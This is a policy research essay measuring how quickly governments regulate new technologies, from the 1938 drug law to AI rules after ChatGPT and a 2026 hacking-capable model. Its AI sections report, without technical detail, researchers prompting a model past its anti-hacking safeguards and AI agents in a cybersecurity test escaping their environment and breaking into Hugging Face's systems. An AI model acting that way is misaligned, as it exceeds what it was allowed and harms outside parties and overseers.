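| Sulfanilamide poisonings, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act signed, June 1938 | 8 months | Bill introduced in June 1933 | 4 years 4 months |
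| Thalidomide news, July 1962 | Drug amendments signed, October 1962 | 3 months | Bill introduced in April 1961 | 15 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Trading-halt rules approved, June 2010 | 5 weeks | Power over stock exchanges' rules, from 1975 | 35 years |
| Atomic bomb, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act signed, August 1946 | 12 months | Draft bill of July 1945 | less than a month |

### Two drug laws

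In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The law did not require safety tests, and the company had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

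The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths on 14 October. It could legally seize the product only because it was misbranded. Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The FDA sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, and they and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

Congress already had a drug bill, which Senator Royal Copeland had introduced on 12 June 1933, the year a best-selling book attacked the existing law. The Senate had passed versions of it in 1935 and in March 1937. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Newspapers, which feared for their advertising revenue, mostly ignored the bill, and the New York Times put it on the front page only once in five years.

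The poisonings most clearly affected the content of the law. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it, which none of the earlier bills had included. This requirement took effect as soon as President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. Hoge points out in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that most of the Act's other provisions did not apply until a year later.

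It is less clear how much the poisonings sped up the Act. The FDA's own history credits the public outcry with pushing it through Congress. But Cavers thought throughout those years that some law would pass, and his account suggests that the timing also depended on a dispute over drug advertising. The bill had died in 1936 because the two chambers could not agree whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police such advertising. In March 1938 Congress gave the job to the Commission in a separate law, which removed a major obstacle.

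Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Its makers withdrew it in Germany and Britain in late 1961. It did not go on sale in the United States at that time, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety under the clause Congress had added in 1938. Most Americans had not heard of the drug until the Washington Post put Kelsey on its front page on 15 July 1962, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

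President Kennedy signed the drug amendments 87 days later. That interval is a poor measure of how fast Congress responds to public attention, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, helped create the attention. He had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was losing momentum. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill.

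Kefauver had wanted the bill to make medicines cheaper, but *Orphans in the Market* notes that the final version had lost most of its provisions on price competition. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it tightened control of clinical trials. That control had clearly been lacking, since the American distributor had already given doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to test on patients. The new rules took effect on 7 February 1963, almost seven months after the Post's story.

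Britain had far more thalidomide victims than the United States and took much longer to act. Officials had been quietly discussing reform, but no bill was before Parliament. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* dates the change in the law to 1971, when the Medicines Act of 1968 came into operation, about ten years after the drug's withdrawal. The lack of a bill probably explains part of the difference. From 1964, British companies also voluntarily submitted new drugs to an expert committee, which made a statute less urgent.

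### The flash crash and the atomic bomb

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down 9.16% on the day. The exchanges had "circuit breakers", introduced after the crash of 1987, but these halted all trading only if the index fell by at least 10%.

On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules that paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The exchanges had written the rules, so the SEC only had to approve them. Market-wide trading pauses already existed, and the new rules applied them to single shares. The rules at first covered only the 500 companies in a leading index and were due to expire in December. Regulators could therefore act in five weeks without deciding whether high-speed computerised trading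 was itself a problem.

The Atomic Energy Act is weaker evidence that a prepared text saves time. Lawyers working for the War Department drafted a bill in July 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, and its sponsors introduced it in October. Many atomic scientists objected that it gave the military too much control. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and President Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946. The first draft started the argument early but did not become law. Government ownership probably did more to speed the law, because there was no private nuclear industry to resist it.

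### Disasters that took longer

The four cases in the table are famous partly because the response was quick, so they are a biased sample. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) examines five disasters that received heavy news coverage: the contamination of the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

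Three of these disasters led to major American statutes, each more than a year later. Congress created the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste 28 months after officials declared an emergency at Love Canal. It required factories to report their toxic emissions 22 months after Bhopal, and it passed an oil pollution law nearly 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The two chambers had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975, so Congress can take well over a year to act after a disaster even when it has been debating the subject for 14 years.

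Kahn tested whether disasters change how politicians vote. The study covers 380 environmental votes in the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002, including 15 on bills or amendments linked to one of the disasters. It compares each member's votes on those 15 with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year, which removes the effect of the member's general views. Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on the disaster-related votes.

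The likely reason is that environmentalists asked for more after a disaster. Sponsors of disaster-related bills took the environmentalist side in 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's voting record, the negative effect almost disappeared. The effect also varied widely by disaster. Members were 15 points more likely to vote the environmentalist way on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on bills that followed Chernobyl.

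Kahn took the votes from a list kept by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. The list mostly leaves out nearly unanimous votes, so it omits the 375–5 vote by which the House passed its oil-spill bill and a 350–10 vote for more training of nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island. On the contested proposals that Kahn studied, a disaster seems to lead to a vote but not reliably to a majority. These results do not show that disasters fail to produce laws.

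Legislators may respond more to a disaster when it hits their own district. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* finds that members of Congress were more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district, although they then did worse in elections. Attention also fades with time. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings during the two-year Congress in which it happened, but only three times during the Congress that began in 1987. New York Times coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years.

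### Technologies without a disaster

Spivak and colleagues compared how Congress reacted to four biomedical breakthroughs: recombinant DNA, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), cloning and stem cells. None of the four caused a disaster that forced a vote. The table gives lags for two of them and for gene editing in human embryos, which Spivak and colleagues also discuss.

| Technology | Start | Response | Lag |
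|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, Britain | First birth, July 1978 | Act passed, November 1990 | 12 years 3 months |
| IVF, Britain | First birth, July 1978 | Licensing began, August 1991 | 13 years |
| IVF, United States | First birth, July 1978 | Law on reporting success rates, October 1992 | 14 years 3 months |
| Human cloning, United States | News of Dolly, February 1997 | Federal funding ban, March 1997 | 9 days |
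| Human cloning, United States | News of Dolly, February 1997 | Federal statute banning it | none by 2017 |
| Embryo gene editing, United States | First published experiment, April 2015 | Restriction in a spending law, December 2015 | 8 months |

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended a licensing authority in 1984. Parliament was divided over embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have prohibited most of it, but opponents used up the time available and the bill did not pass. Doctors and scientists ran a voluntary licensing scheme from 1985 until the statutory regulator took over in 1991.

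In the United States, 32 bills mentioned IVF between 1977 and 1982, but 30 of them were about abortion, and most of those tried to establish that life begins at conception. Federally funded IVF research still stopped, more or less by accident. The government required an ethics board to approve such research, then let the board lapse without removing the requirement, so nobody could get approval until Congress ended the rule in 1993. Private clinics kept operating under ordinary medical law.

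Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning on 4 March. The restriction was only partly new, because a clause in spending laws since January 1996 had already stopped the health department from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, including by cloning. Congress has to renew this clause, known as the Dickey–Wicker amendment, every year.

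Seven bills in 1997 and 1998 would have banned human cloning, but none passed. The House approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Spivak and colleagues think legislators may have been unable to agree on whether to ban only the cloning of babies or also the cloning of embryos for research. As many as 17 states passed bans. A private laboratory in another state could still attempt human cloning because no federal law specifically made it a crime, although the FDA announced in 1998 that anyone trying it would need the agency's permission.

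Two of these cases suggest that legislatures can act quickly without a disaster. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. Nineteen days later, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman. Britain already had a regulator, and hardly anyone wanted to defend cloning a baby.

The United States also moved quickly to restrict gene editing of human embryos. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited the genes of non-viable human embryos. In December Congress barred the FDA from spending money to consider applications to use embryo editing in patients. Because researchers need the agency's consent for such treatments, this effectively banned them. The restriction was part of a large budget law, which made it much easier to enact than a separate bill.

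IVF and cloning both raised the question of what protection an embryo deserves, and legislators strongly disagreed about it. These cases can't show how much of the delay came from that dispute and how much from the lack of a disaster. The study's counts of bills are also limited because each stops after a chosen number of years. The IVF count ends in 1982, a decade before the first federal law on clinics.

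Spivak and colleagues also argue that waiting did little harm, since the feared uses of cloning never appeared, and they advise Congress to let a science mature before restricting it. That advice relies on hindsight, because a legislature in 1997 could not have known that human cloning would prove technically difficult or that it would attract little demand.

### An early compilation

In June 2013 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compiled notes on how long Western governments take to respond to new technology. The main examples were computer hacking, high-frequency trading and driverless cars. For each, Gwern estimated when the technology became feasible and looked for the first relevant law or serious enforcement. Gwern concluded that responses take years, roughly on the scale of political cycles, so AI could develop for half a decade or more without meaningful political control.

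Measuring the delay from when a technology becomes feasible, rather than when it becomes publicly salient, can make it much longer. Gwern counts a delay of decades for hacking, from the people who manipulated telephone networks in the 1960s to the federal laws of the mid-1980s. But hacking became a national story only in the summer of 1983, with the film *WarGames* and real break-ins by teenagers in Milwaukee. Congress passed its first computer-crime statute about 15 months later, in October 1984. A senator had introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, and prosecutors had been using fraud laws against telephone hackers since the early 1970s.

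The end date is just as uncertain for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Gwern thought the SEC's early rule changes had done little and expected no significant regulation in New York or London for years. The forecast was accurate for London, where EU rules on computerised trading did not apply until January 2018, seven years and eight months after the flash crash. But in the United States, the SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to check traders' orders before they reached the market. If that rule counts as significant regulation, the American lag was six months.

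The notes also cite a 1979 study of car insurance, which found that the time between price changes was 11 months in unregulated states and 21 months in regulated ones. This measures how regulation slows companies rather than how quickly governments regulate. Gwern's examples are useful leads, but they are few and were not chosen or dated by a fixed rule.

### New laws without new capacity

The Atomic Energy Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army in January 1947. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics came to see this as a conflict of interest. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, 29 years after Hiroshima.

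A fairer measure starts in 1954, because there were no private reactors to oversee before then, and gives a lag of just over 20 years. The old commission also had inspectors and issued licences, so the safety regulator lacked independence more than staff. Independence was not enough, and after Three Mile Island in 1979 the new commission expanded a programme that stationed at least two inspectors near every plant.

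Drug regulators had a different problem, the number of medicines already on sale. The 1962 amendments required proof that these worked, as well as new drugs, but the FDA only began a systematic review in 1966 and was still finishing it in the 1980s. Britain's Medicines Act exempted thousands of existing drugs. In 1975 the government set up a committee to examine them, and it finished in 1990, almost three decades after thalidomide was withdrawn.

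The rule lag after the flash crash was five weeks, the time the SEC took to approve trading halts. But the SEC had no single record of orders across the markets, which made the crash hard to reconstruct. It proposed such a record in May 2010, and brokers began reporting to it in June 2020, a capacity lag of at least ten years.

How much capacity an agency needs to carry out a law depends on who has to do the work. Kahn reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion on some 1,500 Superfund sites by 2000, whereas its programme for reporting toxic emissions cost it $6.6 million in 2004. Many of the waste sites had no owner the agency could order to clean them up. Factories could measure and report their own emissions, so the agency only had to check a sample of them.

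## Artificial intelligence since ChatGPT

No disaster preceded the first rules for generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity alone led governments to start work within months. A second round of responses began in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in major software without human help.

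Response times for ChatGPT and Mythos need to be measured separately because anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas most people could only read about Mythos. Mythos is the closer comparison for a developer deciding when to disclose a capability.

### The first clock: ChatGPT

A count of newspaper articles would probably date public salience to December 2022 or January 2023, so measuring from the day of ChatGPT's release makes each lag a month or two too long. This hardly matters for most of the responses below.

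| Response | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Existing privacy law | Lifted in April 2023 |
| China's generative AI measures apply | 15 August 2023 | 258 | New regulation under existing statutes | In force |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Partly a 1950 statute | Revoked in January 2025 |
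| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | New statute | In force |
| California's SB 53 applies | 1 January 2026 | 1,128 | New statute | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act applies | 1 January 2027 | 1,493 | New statute | Signed, not yet applicable |

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after publishing fuller privacy information, letting Europeans object to the use of their data and adding an age check.

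The Italian authority could act this quickly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018. It also helped that OpenAI had no European headquarters. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office normally takes the lead. OpenAI has since put that office in Dublin, so an Italian order against it would be harder to issue today. A privacy law also could not have done much about a chatbot that helped people break into computers.

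China's internet regulator published draft rules on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release, and the final version in July. Companies offering the Chinese public chatbots that might influence opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies that kept their models for internal research did not have to comply. Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect.

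ChatGPT's release is a poor start date for China, because OpenAI did not offer it there and most of the public excitement came early in 2023. Measured from then, the lag was probably nearer six months than eight and a half. Chinese regulators had also adopted rules on "deep synthesis" five days before the release, mainly because of faked video. Those rules also covered computer-generated text, and they applied from 10 January 2023. Counting them as the first binding rule gives a lag of 41 days, but the regulators could not have been responding to ChatGPT.

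In the United States, committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023, a recognition lag of 98 days after ChatGPT's release. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. President Biden then signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of its provisions instructed federal agencies to write guidance and reports and placed no duty on companies.

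One part of Biden's order did bind companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start demanding these reports, so the American rule lag was closer to 424 days than to 334. The department proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

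### The EU's AI Act

The EU's main response, the AI Act, took much longer. It applies in stages, and the table gives the time in months from ChatGPT's release.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | −19 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 12 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
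| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Rules for most high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 60 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 68 |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, so it left out general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. National governments had begun to fill this gap before ChatGPT appeared. Their joint draft, agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already contained a short section on general-purpose AI. The 32-month lag therefore understates how long the EU had been working on the Act as a whole, and slightly understates how long it had been working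 on these models.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year after their duties began. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules by 16 months for most systems and 12 months for those built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies would use to prove compliance were not ready. The FAA had the same problem with Remote ID for drones. A forecast made in August 2024 from the Act's original dates would have been wrong by at least a year for the high-risk rules but correct for the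 rules on general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California needed two attempts to enact a law regulating developers of the largest AI models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required them to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a less demanding bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

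New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act applies from January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release, and gives oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

Both laws still face a challenge from the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. A president cannot revoke a new statute alone, but it could still be reversed.

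### Testing institutes with few powers

Britain was the first of the three governments to build specialist capacity. It announced a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, recruited researchers from leading AI companies and began testing models before their release. Parliament has passed no statute for frontier AI, and the institute has no legal power to stop a release or demand access to a model, so it can test only what companies agree to share.

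The United States announced its own AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the day before Britain did. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million in March 2024, compared with Britain's initial £100 million. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI also tests models by agreement. The newsletter Superintelligence lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that signed such agreements with CAISI in the spring of 2026. Microsoft signed a broader agreement with the British institute on the same day it signed with CAISI.

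The Commission created its AI Office in January 2024, nearly 14 months after ChatGPT's release, and said it would employ more than 140 people. That is about a quarter of Ofcom's online safety staff, but Ofcom oversees vastly more companies than the few dozen that make general-purpose models. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can call on a power to fine, which it acquired in August 2026. Its capacity lag is therefore at least 44 months. The lag will be longer if the first serious case shows that 140 people are too few or lack the skill to examine a frontier model.

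How quickly Britain and the United States responded depends on what their AI institutes are expected to do. Britain's institute could competently evaluate a model within about a year, but after four years neither country has given its institute the power to compel a company to cooperate. By contrast, Australia's eSafety regulator had a binding rule to enforce but lacked some of the powers it needed to gather evidence.

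### The second clock: Mythos

Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Worried by signs of unusual ability during training, the company had reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours beforehand, which it had not done with any earlier model. It announced the model on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. It decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking skills, and instead gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software.

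The internal-public gap, the time between a capability existing inside a company and the public learning of it, was at least 42 days. It was probably somewhat longer, because the capability must have existed in training before staff could use it. Some officials learned of it sooner than the public, because Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in the risk assessment it published on 7 April.

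| Event | Date in 2026 or 2027 | Days after the announcement | Binding on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff begin using Mythos Preview | 24 February | −42 | – |
| Anthropic announces it | 7 April | 0 | – |
| Executive order on access before release | 2 June | 56 | No |
| Export-control order | 12 June | 66 | Yes |
| Commerce Department lifts the controls | 30 June | 84 | – |
| White House accord | 29 September | 175 | No |
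| First deadlines under the accord | 31 December | 268 | No |
| Later deadlines under the accord | 31 January 2027 | 299 | No |

By 7 April, California's SB 53 had been in force for three months, and Anthropic tested Mythos against the compliance framework it had written for that law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had also begun, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. American laws against computer intrusion, from the 1980s, covered anyone who used such a model for an attack. But no American law required a developer to show a model to the federal government before releasing it.

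### The executive order of 2 June

Officials were working on a response within about two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the government as it developed the approach in the June order, which puts the start of that work around 21 April. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, but Trump postponed it because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised order twelve days later.

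The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days for its review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days and appears in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, agencies first develop a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners can come much earlier than the public release, although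 news reports often describe the arrangement as a month's access before public release.

Anthropic's own dates show how much the length of the review matters. If these terms had been in place in the spring, the government could have had Mythos for the full 30 days from 8 March, twelve days after staff began using it, without delaying its release. A 90-day review starting on the first day of internal use would have lasted until 25 May and kept the model from the people repairing software for another seven weeks.

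Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. But it does bind federal agencies. The Treasury, for example, had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate to find and fix software flaws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) focuses mostly on this defensive work. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes the order as having "significant institutional architecture" and calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The second claim overlooks CAISI, which had signed its latest testing agreements weeks earlier. But the order did bring in the NSA, which has far more money and hacking expertise than CAISI.

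Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. It was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not. The president acted 56 days after the disclosure, but because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell when it began operating or how many companies use it.

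### The export-control order of 12 June

Ten days after disclaiming any power to license AI models, the government took one off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. In a letter that arrived on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

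The order covered foreigners in the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the rule did not apply. Congress wrote the export-control statute with physical goods and technical know-how in mind, and the law is poorly suited to a service with hundreds of millions of users.

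The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same things, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic has an interest in its version, but it published a list of the models it had tested, which others could check. The department's letter gave no details of its concern.

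The controls ended in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the first approval, for a group of American organisations using Mythos 5, to 26 June. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to both Anthropic and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. In the meantime it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

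The government had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the release, but the tests did not prevent the order. CAISI and the office that runs export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, yet a company that submits a model for testing cannot assume that officials elsewhere in the department will accept the result.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for tests and a team for joint research. These promises are soft law, but Anthropic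 is unlikely to treat them as optional after losing its main product for 19 days. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, apparently without a formal order.

The order's speed depends heavily on the starting date. It came 66 days after Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, but only three days after the release of the models it covered. The three-day figure is better evidence of how quickly an official can sign a letter when the power already exists. The 66-day figure is also an awkward measure of the response to Mythos Preview, because the order did not mention that model and Anthropic's partners kept it throughout.

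### The accord of 29 September

The next step was an industry-wide set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). They explain that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers the term.

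The companies committed to internal controls, safety teams, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Its supporters called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarizes the terms as an instruction to the companies to "police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

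The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
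- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might wait a year or more for an audit. That date marks only a promise to begin, so the first completed audit would be a better end date for measuring the lag.

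The accord probably owed something to both the disclosure of Mythos and a later break-in. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. The accord came about two and a half months after the break-in and nearly six months after the disclosure of Mythos.

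### Responses to the July break-in

On 16 November, about four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI over it. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit becomes binding only if a court makes an order, so this case has not yet ended the rule lag for agents that escape from tests.

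The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, weeks after the break-in. By mid-October it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other systems.

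Some lawyers quoted in the same report think the AI Act's research exemption may put such tests outside the Act's scope. If they are right, the Commission would have the staff and the power to fine but no applicable rule, much as the FAA had a drone register that did not lawfully cover most hobbyists. European legislators wrote the exemption when the main danger seemed to come from products already on sale, so it is poorly suited to a capability that causes harm before its release.

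### Why the quick responses did not last

Four responses in these two cases bound companies within about 14 months of the starting date for their case: Italy's order, China's measures, the American reporting requirement of 2023 and the export controls of 2026. All four used existing government powers. By early December 2026, only China's measures were still in force. The statutes in Europe, California and New York took 32 to 49 months to apply, and all still stand, though the EU has postponed part of its Act.

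One explanation is that an official who can impose an order alone can also withdraw it alone, whereas a legislature needs another majority to repeal a law. China's regulator avoided this kind of reversal because it used existing statutes to write a permanent regulation and no election was going to replace the government.

The three reversals had different causes, and only one was a defeat for the policy. Italy's authority and the Commerce Department lifted their orders after the companies changed their products, and the department kept its power to act again. Trump revoked the 2023 order because he opposed it, which ended the duty to report. Developers should therefore expect that an order under existing authority may bind them within days and that its terms will change within months. Comparing these orders with statutes is also a little unfair, since SB 53 has been in force for less than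 a year and opponents have had little time to overturn it.

### What Congress has passed

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute that required frontier developers to test a model, report on it or delay its release. The federal rule lag on the first clock is therefore already just over four years and has not ended. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with only one harmful use of AI. Congress has also declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

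Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that Pillsbury described in June. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause.

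Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day, 3 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, about 27 months after Anthropic announced Mythos and 67 months after the release of ChatGPT. The real date would almost certainly be later, because unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The regulator would also have to hire evaluators who could otherwise work for the companies they inspect, and CAISI's early budget of $10 million gives little idea of what that would cost.

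## Turning the cases into an estimate

Four years after ChatGPT's release, neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law for frontier AI. Any estimate of the response lag has to include cases like these, although nobody knows how long their lags will be.

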